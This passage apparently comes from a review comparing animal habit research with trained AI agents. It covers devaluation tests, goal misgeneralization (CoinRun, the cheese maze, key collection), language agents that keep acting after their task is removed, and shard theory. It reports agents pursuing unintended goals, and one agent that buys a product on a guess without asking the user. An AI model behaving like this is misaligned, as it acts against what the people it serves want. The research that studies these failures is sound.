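The plans therefore influence what the network does and are not just a by-product of its decisions. They also became easier to decode at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra time.

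Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in another network of this type. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. Many channels each represent movement in a single direction, so a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. The network first activates short stretches of path next to boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and remove its last few steps, so another path can grow. Stronger paths also suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

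The weights that extend a path encode how a move changes a position. They are part of a model of the game, even though the network was not trained to predict what would happen next. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these weights 1.4 times as strong, the network could solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

The experiment closest to a lesion erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channel from the current screen. Erasing the 59 channels that represent paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The difference is not due only to the number of channels, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

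### From the training rule to the trained policy

A model-free training rule can produce either a habitual policy or one that plans. A policy-gradient rule made the lever-pressing policy in the earlier example insensitive to devaluation, and a rule of the same kind produced planning in Sokoban. The rule determines how reward changes the weights, but not what the network computes with them. If predicting consequences leads to more reward, and the network is capable of it, a model-free rule can strengthen the computations that make those predictions.

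This weakens the argument from habits as a general prediction about AI. Trained policies may still be habitual, but training with a model-free algorithm does not by itself make that likely.

The Sokoban results don't show that most policies plan. Sokoban rewards foresight unusually strongly, and the network's grid-shaped layers suit the game's board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a typical environment. The experiments also changed routes and obstacles but not the value of getting a box onto a target. A network can be good at finding a way to its usual goal without being able to respond when that goal loses its value.

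In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the network began to benefit from extra thinking time within the first 70 million steps of training. With more training, the benefit grew for hard levels but shrank for medium ones. Rats also pause less at a junction as they become familiar with a maze. The network might have come to rely less on planning in the medium levels, as a habit account would suggest, or it might have become fast enough at planning to finish without extra time.

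Guez and colleagues doubt that a definition of planning should exclude a network that learned to copy a planner almost perfectly just because it contains no explicit search. Their behavioural approach works well for describing what a network does in tested situations. The internal evidence is more useful for predicting what it will do when an outcome changes, because a planner and a large set of learned responses can behave identically until then.

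### Could researchers silence a habit in a network?

Smith and Graybiel's first silencing result provides a standard for identifying separate circuits in a trained network. Researchers would need to find a part of the network whose removal makes the policy respond to a change in an outcome's value that it previously ignored. Removing that part should not affect performance when the outcome still has value, just as the rats kept running to the good reward. For a double dissociation, removing some other part should make an outcome-sensitive policy stop responding to such changes, while leaving its trained behaviour intact.

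The Sokoban experiments do not meet this standard. Erasing the path channels made the network worse at the game, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not report that this uncovered a habit. Finding a part that controls actions is not enough either. Eight of the network's channels represent the next move, and changing them could redirect the network about 99% of the time. But both planned moves and fixed responses would pass through these channels, so silencing them would be more like paralysing a rat than removing its habit.

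Networks are easier to experiment on than brains. A researcher can run the same network on the same situation with and without a particular part, then restore that part exactly. The researcher can also easily compare the effect with that of removing an equal number of randomly chosen units, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, and test the result in situations that were not used to find the part.

A trained network may not have separate habit and goal-directed systems. Mice appear to have separate learning signals for rewards and for actions, but training a network on a single loss doesn't particularly favor keeping the two systems apart. The same units could contribute to both. Even in the small Sokoban network, where each channel lines up with the board, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Language models are far larger and have no such layout to help with interpretation.

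A failed attempt to silence a habit in a network would also be difficult to interpret. The rats became flexible again because they had already learned which reward was in each arm. A policy made up entirely of learned responses would have no such knowledge to use, and removing some of them would only make it less capable. Before trying this, researchers would need to show that the network represents the outcome and that this representation can affect its actions.

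## Devaluation tests for trained networks

Setting an outcome's reward to zero does not devalue it for a policy with fixed weights. The policy still receives the same observations and computes the same action probabilities, so it keeps pressing the lever whether it plans or only responds to cues. In rat experiments, lithium chloride devalues food pellets by making the rat ill. A test on a network likewise has to convey the outcome's lower value, through the network's inputs or through further training.

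A few policies do take reward as an input. The discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Models don't get reward* gives the decision transformer, a type of network, as an example.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on a network trained like the one in the two-step task. With its weights fixed, the network could still learn which of two options gave more reward in each new episode, but it performed at chance when the researchers removed the reward input. However, this network learned from the rewards that followed its choices, much as rats do when the food returns after extinction. A devaluation test has to provide information about the outcome's value some other way.

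| Change to the outcome | Closest experiment on rats or people | What continued responding could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reward becomes zero, with weights fixed and no notice | None | Nothing, because no policy could respond |
| Reward becomes zero while training on the task continues | Restoring the devalued food | Slow relearning |
| Separate training makes the outcome worthless | Pairing food with illness away from the lever | A habit, or a failure to combine two things learned separately |
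| A statement in the context says the outcome is worthless | Announcing that some coins now cost points | A habit, or a failure to understand or use the statement |

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a test in which a simulated agent practised pressing a lever for between 100 and 2,000 trials, then had 750 more trials in which pressing earned nothing. Because the agent could relearn during those later trials, how much it pressed at the end partly measured how quickly it could unlearn the action rather than whether it had represented the outcome.

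### Separate training or a statement

Devaluing the outcome in a separate training phase is closest to the procedure used with rats. Suppose a network earns blue coins by responding to one cue and red coins by responding to another. The experimenter then removes both cues and offers the network coins to accept or refuse, with a penalty for accepting blue ones. Afterwards the cues return, but responses earn no coins and the weights stay fixed. If the network refuses blue coins but still makes the response that used to earn them, it resembles a rat that presses a lever for a pellet it would reject.

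The red coins provide a control. If the network responds less to both cues, the extra training may have harmed its overall performance, just as injections might leave a rat weak. A second copy of the network can train for the same number of steps on neutral material, much as control rats receive the injections without the pairing.

Persistence would still be hard to interpret, because the network might know both that the response earns blue coins and that blue coins are worthless, yet be unable to combine the two facts. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that could recite a code but not apply it from memory. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that language models often fail questions that require two facts, even when they can answer a question about each fact separately. Sometimes a model retrieves the linking fact, but its later layers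 do not use it.

Putting both facts in the context would help separate these explanations. If the network then stops responding for blue coins, it probably failed earlier because it didn't combine what it had learned. If it keeps responding, while an untrained copy given the same facts stops, the trained response is probably overriding information the model could otherwise use.

Devaluation by statement doesn't require a model to combine facts from separate training, but the model may understand a statement about an outcome without changing its behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different animals. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted 94.4% of new ones. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant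 abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

Judges who did not know the outcomes preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Work done under an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better work. Some outcomes did affect the work. Work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated cause, though developers had probably trained the models against such causes.

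This is evidence that a stated outcome can have little influence on a model even when the model ranks it highly. It is weaker evidence of habit, because the researchers did not train an action with the outcome and then devalue the outcome. Also, a preference expressed in a choice between two options may not be the kind of desire that motivates better writing.

### The design proposed by Schulz and Scheuber

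Schulz and Scheuber propose, but have not run, a devaluation experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. One is a deficit in goal-directed control, where the record of which response earns which outcome is weak. The other is excess habit, where the link from the cue to the response is too strong.

A devaluation test would start with identical copies of an agent that earns rewards for responding to cues. Researchers would train one copy briefly and another at length. They would then devalue an outcome, either through a separate training phase or by telling the agents that it has lost its value, and test the agents without feedback. They would also test what each agent has learned about the outcomes, and silence the pathway from cue to response.

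| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of outcomes | Effect of silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit in goal-directed control | Similar insensitivity after brief and extended training | Impaired | Agent remains insensitive |
| Excess habit | Insensitivity only after extended training | Intact | Agent becomes sensitive again |

A language model could reproduce the behavioural results of excess habit because its training text describes how habits work. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore ask other models to predict those results in advance. If those models predicted correctly, a match would not show whether the tested model had a habit or was imitating what people have written about habits. Silencing is more informative because it changes the network's internal activity while the text it reads stays the same.

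The design also includes a control copy that receives none of the training. The researchers would instead describe the training history in its context, then give it the same test. If this copy also kept responding for the devalued outcome, reading about the training would be enough to produce the effect. If it did not, the training would have had an effect beyond that of the description. This comparison works only if the copy can use such a description on another task, since a small model might ignore any long account of its supposed past.

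Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that the control is imperfect, because reading about training and going through it may have different effects. Even so, it would improve on existing practice. They reviewed 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states, and none that used a machine trained on text included such a control.

The two explanations do not cover every possible result. Long training might weaken an agent's knowledge of outcomes if it can earn reward without using that knowledge. Insensitivity would then appear only after extended training, as excess habit predicts, but alongside impaired knowledge of outcomes, as the other explanation predicts. The silencing test requires separable pathways, which Schulz and Scheuber say current networks rarely have.

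### A maze with a built-in habit system

Researchers can get around the problem of separable pathways by building them into the network. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot with a camera to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit. Its habit pathway used only what the robot had observed, while its goal-directed pathway also used an image of the place to reach. The robot averaged the outputs of the two pathways, giving more weight to the more certain one, as in Bogacz's model.

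The researchers changed the goal image from the left exit to the right one after 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 training steps. Over the next two trials, robots trained for the two shorter periods shifted strongly towards the right exit. Those trained for longer shifted less, because the habit pathway had become more certain and more influential.

This closely resembles the effect of overtraining in rats, and the researchers measured it before the robots had much chance to relearn. However, they designed the competition between pathways and gave the robots the new goal directly, so the robots did not have to work out that the left exit had lost its value. The experiment shows that this kind of arbitration can make a trained network less flexible, but not that ordinary training creates a habit system.

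### Agents that continue without a task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, came closer to testing ordinary language models for habits. They used three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online store). They took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models still received the earlier actions, the current observation and the available options, and the prompt allowed them to ask a question instead of acting.

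GPT-5.6-Sol, the most capable of the five models tested, often carried on. It carried on much more often when the context suggested a specific next step. For example, if an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. If it has picked up the phone but not gone anywhere, its destination is still unclear.

| Environment | GPT-5.6-Sol acted, all cases | Context suggested a next step | Choice still open |
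|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

Although this looks like a situation triggering an action without any goal, the earlier actions are also evidence of what the user wanted, because they came from runs in which an agent was working on the real task. A model that takes over partway through can therefore make a reasonable guess about the goal. Acting on that guess is harder to defend when the action costs money. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was missing, assumed that the grey curtain already selected was the right one, and bought it.

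Another experiment provides better evidence that the models were not just making sensible guesses. Liu and colleagues gave them tasks that were incomplete or contradictory from the start of an episode and allowed them to ask for the missing details. One ScienceWorld task, for instance, no longer specified which of two boxes to use for each result. The five models asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 episodes. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld fell from 84.0% with the full task to 52.0%. It asked nothing in 59 of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full task but failed with the incomplete one.

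### Longer training and unsuitable actions

To test whether training contributes to this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven smaller models on recorded runs with complete task descriptions. They tracked each model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier piece of text. Over 800 training updates, attention to the task description fell overall, while attention to the current observation rose.

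A model that pays less attention to the task may still use it, since later parts of the text can carry the same information. The researchers therefore also tested behaviour by substituting a task for which the recorded next action was wrong, while keeping the rest of the context fixed. If the recorded action was to select a blue product, for example, the new task might require a red one. They built 458 such cases and counted how often each model still took the recorded action.

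| Model | ALFWorld, before and after training | ScienceWorld, before and after | WebShop, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4%, 21.1% | 0.5%, 10.2% | 10.0%, 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6%, 14.3% | 0.6%, 6.6% | 7.4%, 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6%, 42.9% | 0.0%, 16.3% | 0.1%, 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0%, 55.0% | 2.2%, 33.1% | 4.9%, 22.9% |

The rate rose in every combination of model and environment except Qwen3-4B in WebShop (20 of 21). It also rose in all three environments when Qwen3-8B trained on a mixture of them, so the effect does not require training on a single environment.

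Part of the increase could come from greater competence. An untrained model may rarely take the recorded action even when it is correct, so it would rarely take it when it is wrong either. A fairer measure of sensitivity would compare how often the model takes the action under the original task and under the new one. However, a model that had learned to choose actions based on the task would become more competent without repeating the wrong action so often.

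Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action, but the wrong actions still became more common between the 20th update and the 800th. In one case, the trained model correctly wrote that two phones had to go in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Most of this training was imitation, but reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the one model tested. After 200 updates, Qwen3-4B's rate of wrong actions rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop.

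### Making the task matter during training

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce a recorded action either by checking the task or by continuing the pattern in the context. Both give the correct answer in training, so the model doesn't have to check the task. In Dickinson's account of habit, a rat that always presses a lever at the same rate never learns what would happen if it pressed less. Similarly, a model that encounters each situation with only one task gets little practice changing its action when the task changes.

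Their remedy, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), adds a comparison between tasks. For each training example, it measures the model's prediction loss on the recorded response under the original task and under a similar but different one. The loss should be higher under the different task, because the response was not written for it. If ρ is the second loss divided by the first, and ρ₀ is that ratio before fine-tuning, the added penalty is:

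0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

Suppose the loss starts at 1.0 under the original task and 1.5 under a different task, a ratio of 1.5. Fine-tuning then reduces the losses to 0.20 and 0.22, a ratio of 1.1. The model now predicts the response much better, but the task makes less relative difference to the loss. The penalty is about 0.09, and training can reduce it by making the response less likely under the different task. There is no penalty if the ratio stays at or above 1.5.

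The researchers tested the resulting models on types of task or product not included in training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average success across the three environments rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the different task at random gave results close to ordinary fine-tuning. An unrelated task may already make the recorded response unlikely, so the model learns little from the comparison.

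A version of the remedy for reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's success rate in ALFWorld from 46.7% to 59.4%, with gains of about four percentage points in the other two environments. It also reduced the rate of wrong actions, but not to its level before training. In WebShop, that rate was 10.0% before training, 34.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 28.4% with the remedy.

### How closely this matches overtraining in rats

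Liu and colleagues compared the same models after different amounts of training. They changed what the models should do and gave no feedback before measuring the next action. In these respects, the experiment resembles a devaluation test after brief and extended practice.

These tests differed from the rat experiments mainly because they changed the instructed task, not the value of an outcome the model had experienced. We could treat the instruction as the model's current desire, so that asking for a red product makes a blue one worthless. Even then, the tests did not show that the model expected its action to produce the wrong outcome. A model that puts a phone in the drawer after naming the safe may have a habit, or it may have failed to work out what the instruction required. The training also differed, since most of the models learned to copy recorded actions, whereas rats learn from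 the food they get by pressing a lever.

The results are good evidence that training can make actions depend more on the situation and less on the task, but only suggestive evidence of habits in the technical sense. To test for those, researchers would have to train the models to earn distinct outcomes, then devalue one outcome before the test.

A long record of acting on one goal in a model's context can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of a simulated trading game in which GPT-4o-mini reduced emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then continued for ten more after the goal had changed to profit. Most models that took over identified the new goal. After the longer record, they typically put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently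 recovered within ten steps. *Technical Report* (2025), which covers earlier experiments of this kind, attributes the drift more to copying patterns in the context than to distance from the instruction. This resembles the effect of repetition on habits, but a new conversation would clear it, whereas the changes Liu and colleagues measured are in the weights.

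## Misgeneralized goals and context-triggered shards

A language agent that carries on after its task has changed may be repeating an action or pursuing a goal it acquired in training. This difference is easier to study in simple games, where agents sometimes show goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that scored well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in situations outside its training distribution.

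Langosco and colleagues gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents with a policy-gradient method on 100,000 randomly generated levels of each game, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few layouts. The researchers then changed one feature of the levels.

### Coins, cheese and keys

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
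|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent could reach | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
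| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In each game, at least two goals would have earned a high reward in training. For example, when chests outnumbered keys, an agent did well if it grabbed every key and opened chests along the way. Half the keys in the test were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to get them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

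Langosco and colleagues suggest that training favours an unintended goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. Varied training can remove the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels made agents much better at going for it. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix with the cheese, because agents kept relying on its usual location until it could appear across quite a large region. To vary training in this way, developers also have to know in advance which features of the training levels will change later.

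A similar failure can occur without reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten example arithmetic problems, each with two unknowns, in which the computer's lines requested both values and then gave the answer. Given 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known.

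### The policy and its value estimate

The CoinRun agent also learned to estimate future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues checked these estimates on 950 images from different points in the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference, so they too had become tied to a place instead of the coin.

The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the policy had followed this estimate, the agent would have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

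The trained policy therefore did not follow the value estimate that had helped to train it. The result also suggests that "reach the end of the level" attributes too much to the policy as a description of its goal. An agent can move right without representing an outcome, so a stimulus-response association could produce this behavior, although the agent also had to deal with obstacles and enemies.

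### Persisting despite negative reward

The CoinRun policy had no way to detect that its rewards had stopped, but *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that could. The agent has to visit five coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changes with each episode. It earns reward for correct visits and loses reward for wrong ones, and it receives its past reward as an input. During training, a partner that knew the right order sometimes accompanied the agent and could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

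The researchers then substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order and never disappeared. The agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually earn 0 or 1.

Even rats with a habit slow down when pressing starts to deliver food they dislike. But those rats are still learning, whereas the agent could adjust only in ways its training had already taught it. Its partners in training had always known the right order, so it had little reason to learn that negative reward could mean a bad partner. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

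An agent that keeps learning can stop persisting in a behavior, though sometimes slowly. In another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which regrew faster when more were standing. It became so good at chopping that it destroyed nearly all of them. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

A game with monsters comes closer to outcome devaluation. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 when a monster hits it. If it has picked up a shield, the hit instead destroys the monster and uses up the shield. Once all the monsters are gone, shields are worthless, and the agent can detect this because it observes the whole board.

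Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen boards without monsters, and after destroying the monsters they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

So the agents adjusted well to the loss of value only if their training had included it. The example of a language model that learns to respond to notices about poisoned pellets follows the same pattern. The agents trained on longer episodes could have learned a simple rule to ignore shields when there are no monsters, so their behavior doesn't show that they predicted what a shield would do for them.

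### Three kinds of persistence

An agent can repeat a fixed movement, such as a left turn, wherever it starts. It can also pursue a fixed goal flexibly, finding new routes to the same place or object. A third kind of persistence is indifference to the reward the designers intended, so that moving its source hardly changes the agent's behavior. This indifference can accompany either a fixed movement or a fixed goal, because it is defined by what the designers wanted, not by how the agent works.

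| Persistence | What stays the same | How to test for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed movement | The action | Start the agent somewhere new | Rats that repeat their usual turn in a cross-maze |
| Fixed goal | The place or object it reaches | Change the route | The agent that goes to the top-right corner of new mazes |
| Indifference to the intended reward | Behaviour when the source of reward moves | Move the coin or cheese | The CoinRun agent and the corner-seeking agent |

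Langosco and colleagues used a statistical test to distinguish fixed goals from fixed movements. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, one as an attempt to reach a particular square and the other as the output of a simple device that reacts only to what is directly in front of it.

The test estimated the probability that scripted paths through a 20 × 20 grid were goal-directed. It gave a probability of 0.9999 to paths that led from new starting points to the goal's old location, and the same to paths that led to its new location. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, then followed it, received only 0.07.

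"Goal-directed" has a weaker meaning here than in psychology, where Heyes and Dickinson ask for evidence of belief and desire. The test checks for a pattern in behaviour, and *Goal Misgeneralization* likewise attributes a goal to an agent if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the agent represents or desires the result.

Even so, an agent that finds new routes to the wrong object is not necessarily acting out of habit in the technical sense. Moving the cheese changes the corner's value to the designers, but the agent may never have been pursuing cheese. To test whether corner-seeking is a habit, researchers would have to devalue the corner itself for the agent.

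Researchers could devalue the corner by starting the agent next to it, in training separate from the mazes, and penalising the agent for going in. They would then fix its weights, put it on the far side of new mazes and withhold reward. If the agent stopped heading for the corner but still moved competently towards other places, that would be evidence that it had been pursuing the corner as an outcome. It would have passed a devaluation test on its own goal while remaining indifferent to the cheese. If it avoided the corner when placed beside it but still headed there in the mazes, its behaviour would look much more like a habit, although it might also have failed to connect the two experiences.

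Kosaki and colleagues did something similar with rats, and found that whether the rats went to the old food location depended on whether they wanted the food. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor *Goal Misgeneralization* tested agents this way. Finding a new route rules out a single memorised movement, but a network could have learned a general rule for stepping towards the top right of any maze, without evaluating what it would find there.

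### What shard theory claims

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people acquire values, and they and others have applied it to trained AI systems. A shard is a learned, context-activated influence on behaviour that past reward has strengthened. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so those thoughts become more likely in similar situations.

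Shard theory starts from the claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* explains that, on this view, trained agents carry out computations that reward strengthened in the past and do not by default try to maximise reward. Setting the reward to zero could leave their behaviour unchanged, as in the policy-gradient example with the lever.

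This process can also lead an agent to pursue a means for its own sake. The agent may keep taking an action that was useful in training only because it led to reward, even when it no longer leads there. The agent that collects surplus keys fits this description.

Shard theory also holds that each of these computations tends to become active in situations that resemble those in which reward strengthened it, so most are inactive at any given time. For example, a person's interest in juice might not affect their behaviour until they are thirsty or notice a carton.

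Several shards can be active at once, and the theory describes them as bidding for what the agent does next. In the simplest version, each shard adds a number to the score of every action it favours and the network converts the total scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(S(a)) / Σ exp(S(a′))

S(a) is the total that all active shards add to action a, and the sum covers every available action. Suppose an agent can turn left towards cheese or right towards a corner. A cheese shard adds 2 to the score for left and a corner shard adds 1 to the score for right, so the probability of turning left is 0.73. In another maze, the cheese is further away and the cheese shard adds only 0.5, so the probability falls to 0.38. The agent usually goes for the cheese in the first maze and the corner in the second, although its weights are the same in both.

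In a richer version, the agent has a world model that predicts what each plan would lead to, and each shard bids for plans whose predicted results include the thing it concerns. Shards can also affect planning indirectly. *Shard theory is it true for humans* discusses a baby whose juice shard brings memories of juice to mind in situations where doing so has previously led to plans for getting some.

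### How shards differ from habits

A shard that only raises the score of an action is very close to a stimulus-response association, but a shard that bids for plans is different. If the baby knows that its parents have moved the juice to another cupboard, a plan-bidding shard will favour going to the new cupboard, whereas a habit would favour the old one.

Devaluation is more complicated. Suppose juice has recently made the baby ill. The juice shard might still favour plans that lead to juice, but another shard that opposes plans leading to sickness could outweigh it. An experimenter who saw the baby refuse juice would conclude that its behaviour was goal-directed, even though the juice shard had not changed.

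The simple version of shard theory resembles Hull's account of learning, and the richer version is closer to Tolman's. An agent could contain shards of both types, which helps the theory fit many kinds of behaviour. But it also means that a devaluation test can't count for or against the theory until someone specifies which shards the agent has.

### Cheese and corner in the maze network

Turner helped to test these ideas on one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had appeared at random within the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed the agent's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the agent had to choose at some point between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner.

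The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, and the number of steps along the path from the decision point to the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. An agent with a single set of preferences could also choose differently in different mazes, just as a shopper who prefers one shop may go to another when it is much closer.

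However, the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This is odd for an agent that compares the lengths of routes, since walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. It seems more likely that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to approach it, which fits the claim that context activates shards.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The researchers found that 11 of these channels track the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. The most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place.

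The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one number out of 32,768 to a high value. This often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. The method worked best for places close to the usual route to the top-right corner. Even changing all 11 channels worked less well than moving the real cheese, probably because the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

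In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. They called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity while the agent chose a move made the agent much less likely to go towards the cheese. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right end was higher up. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner.

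| Change | Effect at the decision point |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on cheese-seeking |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No reduction in corner-seeking |

Applying both successful changes at once produced both effects, which is some evidence that cheese and corner influence the network separately. It falls short of the double dissociation researchers found in the striatum, because the team could suppress cheese-seeking but not corner-seeking.

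These experiments also don't establish that the network values cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the vector may carry information about where the cheese is. Similarly, removing food from a rat's maze would not make the food less valuable to the rat. A learned response of stepping toward visible cheese could explain the results, even if the network doesn't represent the value of reaching it.

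If shards exist in networks, they may not be separate parts. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the maze work to an agent with several objects to collect. Strong negative activity marked regions of interest on the network's internal map and became much more positive as the agent collected the objects. The network did not develop specialised channels for choosing among them.

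### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that shard theory makes few precise predictions. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* grants that policy-gradient training produces shards, but finds the definition so broad that little follows from it. The prediction that actions become more likely after reward is close to a description of the algorithm. The definition also covers only computations that helped get reward, but training can strengthen a useless action that happened to come just before reward. Turner has acknowledged that calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

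The maze study is the best reply to this objection. Turner's group also published a post about predictions for the results, which *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) lists before the main findings. (TurnTrout is Turner's forum name.) The study supported the expectation that a trained network would have several context-dependent goals, but the theory did not specify how strongly each distance would matter. The researchers tested eleven maze features and based their main analysis on three that had consistent effects.

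Another complaint, raised in the discussion of *An ML interpretation of shard theory*, is that the theory contains little that is new. One participant suggests that its supporters are reinventing behaviourism, except that they now build agents for which it is true. A defender replies that behaviourism is wrong and differs from shard theory in important ways. This reply is fair if behaviourism means Hull's theory, which had no place for a world model, but weaker if it includes Tolman's cognitive maps.

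The connection to neuroscience is also loose. *Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that shards capture how conditioning depends on context but leave out much of human learning. People acquire many long-term aims by imitating others and being told things, without direct reward. They can also deliberately direct their attention, which depends partly on different brain networks from those that make a rewarding object stand out. Conditioning can make someone reach for juice without creating a concept of juice in their world model, so it needn't produce the richer type of shard.

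Supporters of the theory point out that people value things that did not exist when the human brain evolved, such as photographs of their own past, so evolution can't have specified all human values directly. This supports the claim that people learn many of their values, but not that they learn them mainly through reward. The objections from neuroscience matter less for AI systems, because developers know which learning rule they used.

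Defenders also disagree with critics about whether shards would remain habit-like in more capable systems. In a comment on *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, one supporter expects advanced AI systems to care about outcomes, because a shard steers most effectively towards what reinforced it if it is sensitive to how the agent's choices bring that about. More training would then make behaviour more goal-directed, whereas rats trained for longer on one lever often become less so.

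*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion from March 2026, considers language models that reason in writing before they act. One contributor thinks shard theory describes current models fairly well, and describes animals better than adult humans, but calls it "dangerously incomplete" for future systems. The theory explains why an agent need not pursue reward, but it does not rule out that a more capable agent will learn what reward is and start pursuing it, or that the agent's shards will merge into a coherent set of goals.

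## How trained behaviour extends to new stimuli

Shard theory holds that a shard becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it, but it doesn't specify how similar the situations must be. Psychologists have measured this in animals by training a response to one stimulus and then presenting others. They plot the results as a generalization gradient, a curve showing how the response weakens as stimuli become less like the trained one.

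### Gradients around a single stimulus

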